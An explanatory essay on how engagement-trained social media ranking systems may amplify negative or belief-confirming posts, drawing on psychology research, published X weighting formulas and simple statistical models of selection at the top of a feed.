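# How ranking systems trained on behaviour come to exploit confirmation bias and negativity bias

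## What ranking systems learn from, and what the two biases are

Social media feeds, search engines and video recommenders hold more material than anyone could look at. A ranking system is the machine-learning software that decides which items a person sees, and in what order. Most such systems learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or the time someone spends on it. Psychologists have described two biases that could skew this record. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, credit and remember whatever supports a belief one already holds. Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad things more attention and weight than equally strong good things. If either bias affects what people engage with, a system trained on their engagement may learn to favour material that is negative or confirms their beliefs, even though nobody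 wrote a rule telling it to.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

A woman who thinks her town council wastes money opens a social media app. Two posts could fill the top slot. In one, a neighbour she follows writes that a bridge has reopened two weeks early. In the other, a stranger writes that the council overspent on the same bridge. A chronological feed shows recent posts from accounts she follows, newest first, so it would include only the neighbour's post. An engagement-based ranking system has to estimate how she would respond to each.

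A platform first gathers candidate posts, since it can't run its full model on every post for every visitor. *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023) summarises how Twitter did this at the time. For posts from followed accounts, Twitter used a model named RealGraph to estimate how likely two users were to engage with each other in any way. The higher the estimate for an author, the more of that author's posts entered the candidate pool. To find posts from strangers, Twitter looked at what similar users had engaged with, and used an algorithm named SimClusters to group users into communities. A post that members of a community had engaged with became a candidate for the others. So behaviour shapes the feed before any ranking. The stranger's complaint about the bridge would probably reach the pool only because people who behave like our user had already reacted to it.

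The next step is prediction. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the core of a modern recommender as a scoring function s(u, i, c), which estimates the value of showing item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day and the device. Matrix factorisation, an older method, can make this estimate without any description of the item. It gives every user a list of numbers, p, and every item another list, q, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The predicted score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted scores fit past behaviour. With films, one entry may come to track the difference between comedy and drama, though no one has labelled it. Current systems mostly use neural networks with richer inputs. In the standard design, one network encodes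 users and another encodes items, which makes it quick to retrieve candidates, and a more elaborate model then ranks them.

A feed usually needs predictions of several behaviours, and something has to turn them into one number. The general formula is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · P(k | u, i, c)

Here k runs over the behaviours that the platform counts, P is the predicted probability that the user will do k when she sees the item, and wₖ is the weight that the platform gives to that behaviour (at least one platform has published its weights, which come up later). The system then sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest first. With invented numbers, the lunchtime choice might look like this:

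| Behaviour | Weight | Probability, "bridge reopens early" | Probability, "council overspent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Score | | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The complaint ranks higher, mainly because of the replies it is predicted to get. If all three weights were 1, the neighbour's post would rank higher instead, by 0.115 to 0.10. The formula has no term for tone or opinion, so any preference for the post that is gloomier and agrees more with the reader comes from the probabilities, which the model learned from people, and the weights, which the platform chose.

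### Why behaviour, and what it leaves out

Platforms rely on behavioural data largely because they have so much of it. Every session produces records at almost no cost, while surveys interrupt people and most people ignore them. De Pasquale and colleagues note that most platforms collect implicit signals such as purchases and viewing time instead of explicit ratings. Researchers have tried to train recommenders on longer-term outcomes such as satisfaction, but the data are sparse and arrive late. Much of the early research came from people who studied how humans use computers, and who asked whether users trusted the recommendations and found them useful. According to the tutorial, the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 to predict how viewers would rate films, shifted much of the field's effort towards accurate prediction.

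A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chooses. Her stated preference is what she says she wants to see when someone asks. The two can differ. For example, our user may write an angry reply under the post about overspending and still say, if asked, that she would like fewer posts like it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds based on participants' stated preferences agreed less with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. The study measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares two ordered lists and counts the top places most heavily. If stated preferences were simply unrelated to engagement, the stated-preference and random feeds should have scored about the same, so it seems that participants tended to rank lower what the engagement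 order ranked higher. At the top of the list, the engagement order also did worse on trustworthiness and credibility.

The study shows that a platform cannot treat engagement as a substitute for asking people what they prefer, but it doesn't show that the stated preferences are the real ones. People who curate a news feed for a researcher may choose items for the reader they would like to be, and the study covers only one age group, news content and a limited pool of items.

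### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) defines the term as looking for or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs", to expectations, or to a hypothesis being tested. He uses it mostly for people who build a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a defence lawyer who knowingly collects only the evidence that helps her client as part of her job.

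Confirmation bias affects at least three things: how people search for evidence, how they interpret it, and what they remember of it. A person can show one of these effects without the others.

The best-known demonstration concerns how people search for evidence. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the triplet 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule it followed. They could propose other triplets, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted the rule. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested it with triplets such as 8-10-12. If the actual rule is "any three numbers in ascending order", every such test gets a yes, and the person never learns that the guess is wrong.

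Evidence D bears on a hypothesis H to the extent that the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), differs from 1. This strategy can produce evidence for which the ratio is exactly 1. A yes to 8-10-12 is certain whether the rule is "successive even numbers" or "ascending numbers", so it doesn't help to choose between them. The triplet 3-5-7 would have separated them, because only the second rule allows it. Nickerson reports the view of the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom that much of what is called confirmation bias is this failure to consider how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false.

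In 1962 Wetherick challenged Wason's reading of his results, objecting that the experimenter cannot see why a participant picks a triplet. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to rule out "ascending even numbers", and only the second is an attempt at falsification. Wason answered with new analyses and further experiments, in which some participants showed that they understood falsification but many did not. Wetherick's objection also applies to platform logs, because a click records a choice but not the reason for it.

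As an example of biased interpretation, Nickerson cites a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a well-off home rated her performance above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor home rated it below. Memory can be biased too. When Deanna Kuhn asked participants to recall their theories and the evidence they had seen, they tended to remember the evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. People can often consider the other side when prompted. In one study, participants who had given reasons only for their own side gave reasons for the other when asked.

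Wason's participants had no stake in the number rule. Nickerson separates this unmotivated form of the bias from the motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, and says both are well documented. Reactions to political content on a feed mostly fall under the motivated form. So although the 2-4-6 task is good evidence that people test ideas one-sidedly even without emotional attachment, it is a rather poor guide to how strongly a committed partisan will favour posts they agree with.

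A related term, selective exposure, covers only the choice of what to read or watch. A person can read only newspapers she agrees with because her family has always bought them, and still weigh what she reads fairly. Confirmation bias can also affect how people treat material they didn't choose, as when a reader goes through a hostile article in her feed looking for mistakes. People often respond to unwelcome evidence by trying to discredit it, and on a social network that can mean a reply or a scornful share, which the system records as engagement. Confirmation bias therefore does not guarantee that content that agrees with the user's views will earn the most engagement. The system's data also reflects some parts of the bias better than others: biased search shows up in clicks and queries, biased interpretation perhaps in likes and replies, and biased memory hardly at all.

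### Negativity bias

Two large reviews made the case for negativity bias in 2001. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman state that in most situations negative events are more salient and potent than positive ones, and more dominant when the two are combined. They open with the example that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a good meal, while no delicacy makes a plate of cockroaches fit to eat.

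They divide the bias into four forms. Negative potency means that a bad event is felt more strongly than a good event of the same objective size, so losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. Steeper negative gradients mean that, as events approach, bad ones grow worse faster than good ones grow better. They call the evidence for this form minimal. Negativity dominance means that a mixture of good and bad events is more negative than the sum of its parts. An example would be a person who finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, but feels worse off when both happen. Negative differentiation means that people have a richer vocabulary, and more distinct emotions, for bad things than for good ones.

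Potency is the form of negativity bias most relevant to a feed, but it is hard to test there. Rozin and Royzman point out that demonstrating it requires a good event and a bad event of equal size on a common scale, usually money. News has no such scale, so if readers click more on a story about a flood than on one about a harvest, they may be more sensitive to bad news, or the flood may have been the bigger event.

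The other review, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), makes a stronger claim. It found that bad events have more power than good ones in close relationships, learning, social networks and major life events, among other areas, and its abstract says there are "hardly any exceptions". One of the review's authors later said in a British Psychological Society interview, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, that the team had searched hard for a real exception and found none, and that none had turned up since.

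This conflicts less than it seems to with Rozin and Royzman, who call the bias "far from universal" and cite a whole book on positive biases. The biases in that book concern matters such as how often people use positive words and report positive experiences, while Baumeister and colleagues compare the strength of good and bad when all else is equal. Good things can be more common even if each bad thing has a stronger effect than a comparable good one. Some psychologists argue that one explains the other, because when bad events are rarer and more urgent, it is useful to expect the good and watch for the bad. On a feed, all else is seldom equal. A funny video competes with a grim headline, and the general principle does not predict which will hold a given person's attention.

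### Bodily reactions to the news

The broadest test with actual news is in Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*. The team tested 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. Each person watched seven BBC World News stories in random order. According to the magazine The Psychologist, five of the stories were international and two were local to the participant's country, one positive and one negative. Finger sensors tracked skin conductance, a measure of arousal that depends on sweat, and pulse, from which the researchers derived heart rate variability as a sign of attention.

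On average, both measures were higher during negative stories. A University of Michigan release, *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, reports that the bias did not reach statistical significance in every country and that individuals varied widely. Roughly two in five participants showed either no bias towards negative news or a bias towards positive news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019).

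A later replication suggests that the average effect is real but small. In *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) showed four of the original clips to participants in a Dutch laboratory in 2022 and 2023, and had usable skin data for 97 of them. Negative news raised skin conductance by a standardised 0.019, against 0.042 in the original, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.325). It also did not differ significantly from the original result, and a small effect remained when the team pooled the two data sets. In the original 2019 data, Dubèl and colleagues count a significant effect in nine of 17 countries. Even in that sample, their statistical model accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in second-by-second changes in skin conductance.

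Participants in the Dutch study rated the positive clips as more arousing than the negative ones, at 6.45 against 4.76 on a nine-point scale, and these ratings bore almost no relation to their skin conductance. However, a muscle above the eyebrow used in frowning responded more to the negative clips. Negative news therefore produces negative feeling fairly reliably, but whether it arouses people more depends on how arousal is measured.

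None of these participants chose what to watch, and their sweating is only indirect evidence of what they would click on. Studies of headlines and sharing, discussed later, test that connection. The individual variation matters more for a ranking system than for a newspaper. An editor with one front page has to serve the average reader, but a personalised feed can in principle learn that a user belongs to the two in five and show her something else, provided that her behaviour reveals it.

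### Biases in the data

Engineers also use "bias" in another sense, to mean distortions in the data a system learns from. Position bias, for example, is the tendency of items near the top of a list to attract attention regardless of their merit. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that in data up to September 2025, the rate at which users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on the highest position in which it had appeared. This pattern may reflect the quality of the posts as well as position bias, because a ranked feed may place better posts higher.

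Popularity bias is the advantage items gain from already being popular. Early engagement brings more exposure, which brings more engagement, so new creators struggle to be noticed. De Pasquale and colleagues add exposure bias, which arises because people can react only to what the system showed them. If our user never replied to a post about the reopened bridge, she may have found it dull, or the system may never have shown it to her.

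The effects of position and popularity can look like a psychological bias in the logs, even though neither has anything to do with whether a post is gloomy or agreeable. An angry post placed at the top for any reason will collect clicks that look like a taste for anger. Random ordering helps to separate the effect of position from a real preference. If a platform shuffled the same posts for many users, each post would spend equal time in each position and the advantage of the top slot would average out, while a real preference for bad news would still show in the clicks.

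## What counts as exploiting a bias

Suppose a platform shuffled its posts and found that people do click more on bad news. A ranking system that showed them more of it might be exploiting a weakness, or it might be giving them what they want. People arguing about social media often fail to separate four claims that need different evidence.

The mildest claim about a ranking system is that it caters to a taste, as when someone who follows six gardening accounts gets more gardening posts. A system amplifies a kind of content if it shows that content more often than a stated baseline would. Amplification can be measured by counting, and it can be good or bad for the user. A system exploits a bias if it uses the bias to gain engagement by showing the user what she would not choose on reflection, or what leaves her worse off. Manipulation is a stronger claim because it implies that the system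 changes what she believes or wants by bypassing her judgement, whereas a feed can exploit a bias she already has without changing her.

### Four conditions

A ranking system exploits a bias if all of these hold:

1. The bias tilts the user's behaviour.
2. The ranking responds to that tilt.
3. The result differs from what the user would choose on reflection, or leaves her worse off.
4. The system's objective gains by it.

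The woman who distrusts her town council could meet all four. She replies to bad news about the council more often than to equally important good news, so the system learns to rank the bad news higher. If someone asked her on a quiet evening, she would say she wanted less of the bad news, but her replies raise the engagement total that the system maximises.

"Objective" here means the quantity that engineers trained the system to raise. It need not be profit, and nobody has to intend to harm her. The condition is needed because some rankings do harm without exploiting a bias. If a software fault filled her feed with gloomy posts that she scrolled past, she would be worse off, but the system would be losing engagement. The ranking also has to respond to the bias itself. If gloomy posts ranked higher only because an advertiser had paid for them, her bias would have played no part.

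### The claim about social learning

In 2023, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues made the best-known claim that ranking algorithms exploit biases. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, quote them as claiming that these algorithms "systematically exploit human social-learning biases" because designers built them to hold attention and keep people on the platform. These biases favour what Brady's team calls PRIME information, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional.

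Brady explains the reasoning in a Scientific American essay, *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*. In our evolutionary past, learning from prestigious people was useful because they were successful and others could copy what they did. Noticing people who broke moral rules was also useful, because punishing them helped the group keep cooperating. On social media, people can fake prestige, and a feed full of moral outrage produces conflict instead of cooperation. Brady calls the amplification of PRIME information a "side effect" of designing for engagement, so his claim does not depend on a plan to exploit these biases, even though the verb "exploit" suggests one.

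Some experimental evidence supports parts of this. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies, with 7,295 participants in total, that used a simulated social media feed. Ranking by engagement amplified political content that was moral, emotional and in line with the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this overestimate was linked to their intentions to post more of it themselves. A mistaken belief about other people is one way of being worse off. The researchers also tested a "bridging" algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across opposing groups. It led participants to underestimate how common some of this content was, so showing less outrage does not automatically make a feed's picture of other people more accurate.

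### Why engagement does not settle it

Milli and colleagues derive a test from claims like Brady's. If an algorithm exploits automatic biases, the content it selects should differ from what people would choose deliberately. If the two match, the algorithm is probably showing people what they prefer.

High engagement with negative posts can't show whether a ranking system is exploiting a bias or giving users what they deliberately sought. Many studies find that emotional posts get more engagement, but users may have chosen to follow accounts that post them. Milli and colleagues compare this with the theory that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some of the viewing may have been deliberate.

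Engagement can mislead even when nobody else's choices are involved. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the authors treat the thoughtful side's preferences as her real ones. After each item, the thoughtful side wants another with probability q. Each item it wants is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of what she could otherwise do with the time. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next without deciding anything. She leaves only when the thoughtful side has had enough and the last item had no such pull. If visits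 are worth making at all, it follows that, on average:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × (items per visit)

The term 1/(1 − q) counts the items she wanted, and p/(1 − p) counts those she consumed only on impulse. With invented values of v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
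| Stays worthwhile for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform can lengthen a user's visits from five items to nine by making its content worthwhile for longer or by making it harder to put down. The visit length recorded in the logs is the same either way, but her net benefit is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the content becomes even harder to put down and p reaches 0.9, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away. Her thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so she stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for users who seem highly engaged until the day they quit.

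They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that everything with impulsive appeal is bad for people. A host who keeps refilling the salad bowl, for example, does no harm. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly distinguishes what tempts users from what enriches them. In simulations, some using real film ratings, an algorithm built on this distinction gave users more enrichment than traditional recommenders did. These models show that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how far they do on any real platform.

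### Why a chronological feed does not settle it either

Comparing an engagement-based feed with a chronological one accounts for whom a user follows, so it is better evidence of exploiting a bias than a count of clicks. But suppose a user follows 300 people who each post about work, family and politics, and the ranking system shows her mostly the politics. The system may be exploiting a bias, or it may be showing her what she would have picked herself if she could follow people only for their politics. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own field and call such evidence far from conclusive.

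The difference between the two feeds can also understate the effect of ranking, because the chronological feed may already contain some of that effect. People tend to follow accounts that a ranking system has already shown them, and authors may learn to write what it ranks highly.

Milli and colleagues showed Twitter users tweets from both feeds, in mixed order, and asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. On political tweets, their answers differed from the algorithm's choices, as the exploitation theory predicts.

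It is harder to say how many people have such a gap between engagement and reflection. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* can't be used to estimate this. All 20 of its participants had a gap, but the researchers wanted to study how people made sense of it and had screened out four people who did not show one.

### Three hard cases

People click on a flood warning partly because it is bad news. The ranking system responds by placing it higher, and engagement rises. This is not exploitation, because a reader would also choose to see the warning on reflection, and it may save her house. It could become exploitation a week later, if the water has gone down and the feed is still showing her footage of flooded cars. The bias and the ranking rule are the same in both weeks, so nobody can tell from the rule alone whether a ranking is exploitative.

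In the next case, a nurse deliberately answers false claims about vaccines because she thinks somebody should. A system that counts replies will show her more false claims, and she may well wish it wouldn't. If so, the system gains engagement by showing her what she would not choose, but her replies come from a sense of duty rather than a bias. One could reasonably say that the system exploits her conscientiousness. It would be wrong to count her replies as evidence of negativity bias.

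The hardest case is a reader who trusts sources that agree with her. If she has checked their reports against later events and found them accurate, her preference is good judgement. But most readers can't check most reports, and *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that even a rational reader will then treat agreement with her own beliefs as a sign of quality. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones, so if she is fairly sure what the truth is, she should expect them to contradict her more often too.

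To put invented numbers into their model, suppose our user thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the council overspent. Half of all newspapers are always right, the other half are right 80 per cent of the time, and she can't tell them apart. She should expect a perfect paper to report overspending with probability 0.7, and a fallible one with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A report of overspending should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the paper is perfect from 50 to 53 per cent, and a report that the council kept to its budget should lower it from 50 to 44 per cent.

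The reader has made no error, so a system that learns to show her agreeable newspapers is not exploiting confirmation bias. It may still harm her. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers that want a reputation for quality slant their reports towards what readers already believe, which can leave everyone worse off. In a well-known 1979 experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported their own view. Psychologists often cite this as evidence of confirmation bias, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that rational readers could respond the same way. A log of clicks on agreeable content would not separate the two explanations either, since even a controlled experiment did not.

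### Why confirmation bias needs an accuracy standard

The reflective test works fairly well for negativity bias, because someone who has spent an hour reading about disasters can often say she would rather not have. It works less well for confirmation bias, because people may reflect on their one-sided reading and approve of it. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the tweets expressed less anger, but fewer came from the political side the user opposed. By the reflective test alone, that second change counts as an improvement.

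The result may apply only to politics. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues compared two Facebook systems. In the News Feed, where people react to friends' posts fairly automatically, white users were less likely to see posts from Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to see posts from Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know, which recommends new friends and where people choose more deliberately. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike these racial and religious preferences.

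Reflection has a further weakness, because people reflect with the same mind that has the bias. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models readers who judge sources by comparing reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. If that reasoning is not very reliable, a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose a reader's hunches about the news have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.15 with her party's line, which is unrelated to the truth. Her hunches will then correlate at only 0.1 with a perfectly accurate source and at 0.15 with one that just repeats the party line, so she will trust the second source more. Seeing sources from both sides doesn't necessarily correct this, since in the model people who see diverse sources can disagree about as much as people who see only their own side's.

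Asking this reader whether she is happy with her feed would reveal nothing wrong. The test under an accuracy standard is whether she ends up with less accurate beliefs than another ranking of the same posts would have given her. Researchers can apply it only where the facts eventually come out. The council's accounts will show whether it overspent on the bridge, but whether the bridge was worth building depends partly on what people value. On questions of that kind, neither standard gives a firm answer, so it is hard to prove that a feed exploits confirmation bias.

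### The case against asking people

Economists have traditionally given more weight to what people do than to what they say. Survey respondents give up nothing by choosing one answer over another, and their answers may not predict their behaviour. They may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear, which psychologists attribute to demand characteristics. On this view, a platform that followed a user's stated preferences would be overriding her actual choices in favour of answers she may have given to make a good impression.

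This objection has force against any single survey, but the usual alternative, inferring preferences from behaviour, works only if the person was choosing, and on a feed she often isn't. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes recommenders as predicting clicks when the aim is to identify preferences. The Facebook comparison doesn't rely on a survey. Both systems learned from behaviour, and the bias appeared where the behaviour was more automatic. The two products differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that automatic behaviour was the cause, but it suggests that some actions are a better guide to preferences than others.

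Stated preferences can also help predict behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If people gave those answers only to sound good, it is hard to see why acting on them would bring people back.

Even so, someone's considered answers don't necessarily reveal what she truly wants. According to a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can know this for certain, and they use "preferences" as shorthand for a person's more considered decisions. The reflective test depends on the same convention. It is most convincing when surveys, deliberate actions and later regret all agree.

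### Where an effect comes from

Whether a ranking exploits a bias is a separate question from how it came to do so. An effect is intended if someone designed the ranking to produce it, foreseen if the people in charge expected it and kept the ranking for other reasons, and emergent if it arises from training on behaviour without anyone aiming for it. An apparent effect is an artefact if it was produced by the way researchers measured it.

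It makes sense to look for artefacts before asking about anyone's motives. A real effect should persist when the method changes, such as when researchers use a different baseline or label posts differently. Milli and colleagues, for instance, had both readers and the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, and the two sets of labels gave similar results. If an apparent preference for angry posts disappeared when the platform shuffled the posts, it would probably be an artefact of their position in the feed.

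An effect is most likely emergent, meaning that the system learned it from users' behaviour, if no rule in the system refers to tone and the effect shrinks when engineers remove the biased behaviour from the training data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model illustrates how this can happen without bad intentions. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats long visits as a sign that they are.

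Showing intention requires documents or testimony about the purpose of a design, because code is rarely enough. In the invented lunchtime feed, a reply counted for ten times as much as a like. That weight favours arguments, but whoever chose it may have been hoping for conversation. Showing that an effect was foreseen requires evidence of what the company knew and when. If a company's researchers reported in March that the reply weight was promoting angry posts, and managers read the report and kept the weight in April, an effect that was emergent in February had become a foreseen one by April.

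## How a model that predicts behaviour picks up a bias

If nobody designed a bias into a feed, it must come from people's behaviour. The model learns to predict that behaviour, including its bias, and the platform weights the predictions to score each post. The feed shows only the highest-scoring posts, and people's responses to them become training data for the next version of the model. The bias can grow at each of these steps, though it doesn't have to.

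### What the weights reward

Twitter, now X, published the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major social media platform. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. (A New York University research centre gave a higher figure in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, where a reply is worth 27 retweets. It probably used the first version of a file that Twitter soon replaced.)

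Suppose Twitter's model had scored the two posts about the bridge. It gives our user a 10 per cent chance of liking the neighbour's good news and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. For the stranger's complaint about overspending, it gives her a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. These probabilities are invented, and if likes and replies are all that count, the scores are:

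good news: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.12

complaint: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 ≈ 0.42

The complaint scores three and a half times as high, although she is only a fifth as likely to like it. CSMaP notes that the formula gave even more weight to replies that the tweet's author answered, but the formula did not distinguish angry replies from grateful ones. If people reply more readily to bad news than to good, a high reply weight makes the system rank bad news higher.

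X no longer uses this formula. In January 2026 it released a new system built on the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The new model still predicts separate behaviours, and xAI's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, still describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. The working weights were released on 13 August. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, and 20 for copying a post's link to share it.

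Two later adjustments would matter to our user. According to a blogger's reading of the code, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow the user back. With the same invented probabilities, the scores become:

| Weights | "Bridge reopens early" | "Council overspent" |
|---|---|---|
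| 2023 | 0.118 | 0.415 |
| August 2026, likes and replies only | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| With the discount for strangers | 0.075 | 0.120 |
| With the discount, and the neighbour follows her back | 0.150 | 0.120 |

The neighbour's post ends up first, even though our user behaves the same way in every row. Together, the two adjustments reverse the order, although neither refers to tone or opinion.

The August weights also include large negative values for signs of dislike: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Before the two adjustments, the complaint leads by 0.085. It would lose that lead if our user's predicted chance of pressing "not interested" on it were 0.2 percentage points higher. X's users can therefore counteract a bias, but only if they, or people like them, press the button often enough for the model to predict it. Replying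 to a post raises its score, even when the user replies out of resentment.

Antipov explains that each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will do something, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. After the release, some readers overlooked this and divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment the next day to correct them. The 2023 reply weight of 13.5 needs the same caution. If replies were 27 times rarer than likes, the two would have contributed equally to the average score, and the weight alone would not show that Twitter valued argument above approval. Whether the reply weight creates a bias depends on how much the predicted probability of a reply varies between posts, and whether it varies with how gloomy they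 are.

X keeps changing the weights its ranking system gives to predicted actions. Mick, an X user who follows each release, reports in the thread *X AI Algorithm Update* that by late 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. He also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which would remove predicted replies from those posts' scores, but he could not confirm that X had switched this on. Anyone applying a study of the 2023 feed to the present one has to allow for these changes.

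Even a complete list of weights leaves out most of what determines a ranking. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences written openly in earlier versions of X's code are now in the trained model, where they can't be found by reading the code. In a piece about the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan wrote that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the data contain the patterns in people's behaviour.

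### Selection at the top of the feed

Even if a platform found weights that everyone agreed were fair, the posts in its feed could still attract more biased engagement than the average post, because the feed would show only the posts with the highest scores.

Let s be a post's engagement score for one user, measured from the average post, and split it into two parts:

s = u + b

Here u is the part that the user would endorse on reflection, and b is the part that comes from her bias. A gloomy post might have a positive b and a cheerful one a negative b. Assume that across posts u and b are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. On average, then, the bias adds nothing. But among posts with a given score, the expected contribution of the bias is:

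E[b | s] = s × var(b) / (var(u) + var(b))

This follows from the standard rule for predicting one normal variable from another: multiply the predictor by their covariance and divide by the predictor's variance. Since u and b are independent, the covariance of b with s is var(b), and the variance of s is var(u) + var(b). When the two variances are equal, the result also follows from symmetry, because u and b are statistically indistinguishable and so each must account for half of any score, on average.

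The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. If u and b each have a variance of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top score among 10 posts therefore averages about 2.18, of which half, or about 1.1, comes from the bias. The same calculation for larger pools gives:

| Posts to choose from | Bias (b) in the top post | Endorsed part (u) of the top post | Endorsed part if the system ranked by u alone |
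|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A post picked at random would have an expected b of zero, and fewer than one in 25 such posts would have a b as high as 1.8. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth. The size of the pool also matters, and JOPR describes a few thousand candidates competing for 35 places on X.

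The table also shows that a feed ranked by engagement can serve a user fairly well. The top post of 100 has an endorsed part of 1.8, compared with zero for a random post and 2.5 for the best she could have had. A user could reasonably find such a feed more useful than a random one and still complain about what it shows her.

These figures are illustrative and depend on the assumptions. For example, if the bias could add at most 1 to a score, it would contribute at most 1 to the top post's score, however many posts there were. If a few posts had a pull far stronger than a normal distribution would produce, they would rank at the top and the bias would contribute more than the table shows.

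The assumption most likely to fail is that u and b are independent. A flood warning attracts attention because it is bad news, and people also want it on reflection, so u and b rise together for such posts. For celebrity feuds, they may move in opposite directions. Suppose b has a variance of 4, u has a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.75. The covariance of u with the score is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so posts with higher scores tend to have a lower u. The highest-scoring of 10 posts would have an expected u of about −0.5, which is worse than a random post.

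The study of young adults' news feeds found that an engagement-maximising order agreed less with people's stated preferences than a random order did. That could not happen if u and b were independent, because a higher score would always imply a higher u. At least among the study's 20 participants, something that conflicts with their stated preferences must have influenced engagement strongly enough to outweigh the part they endorse.

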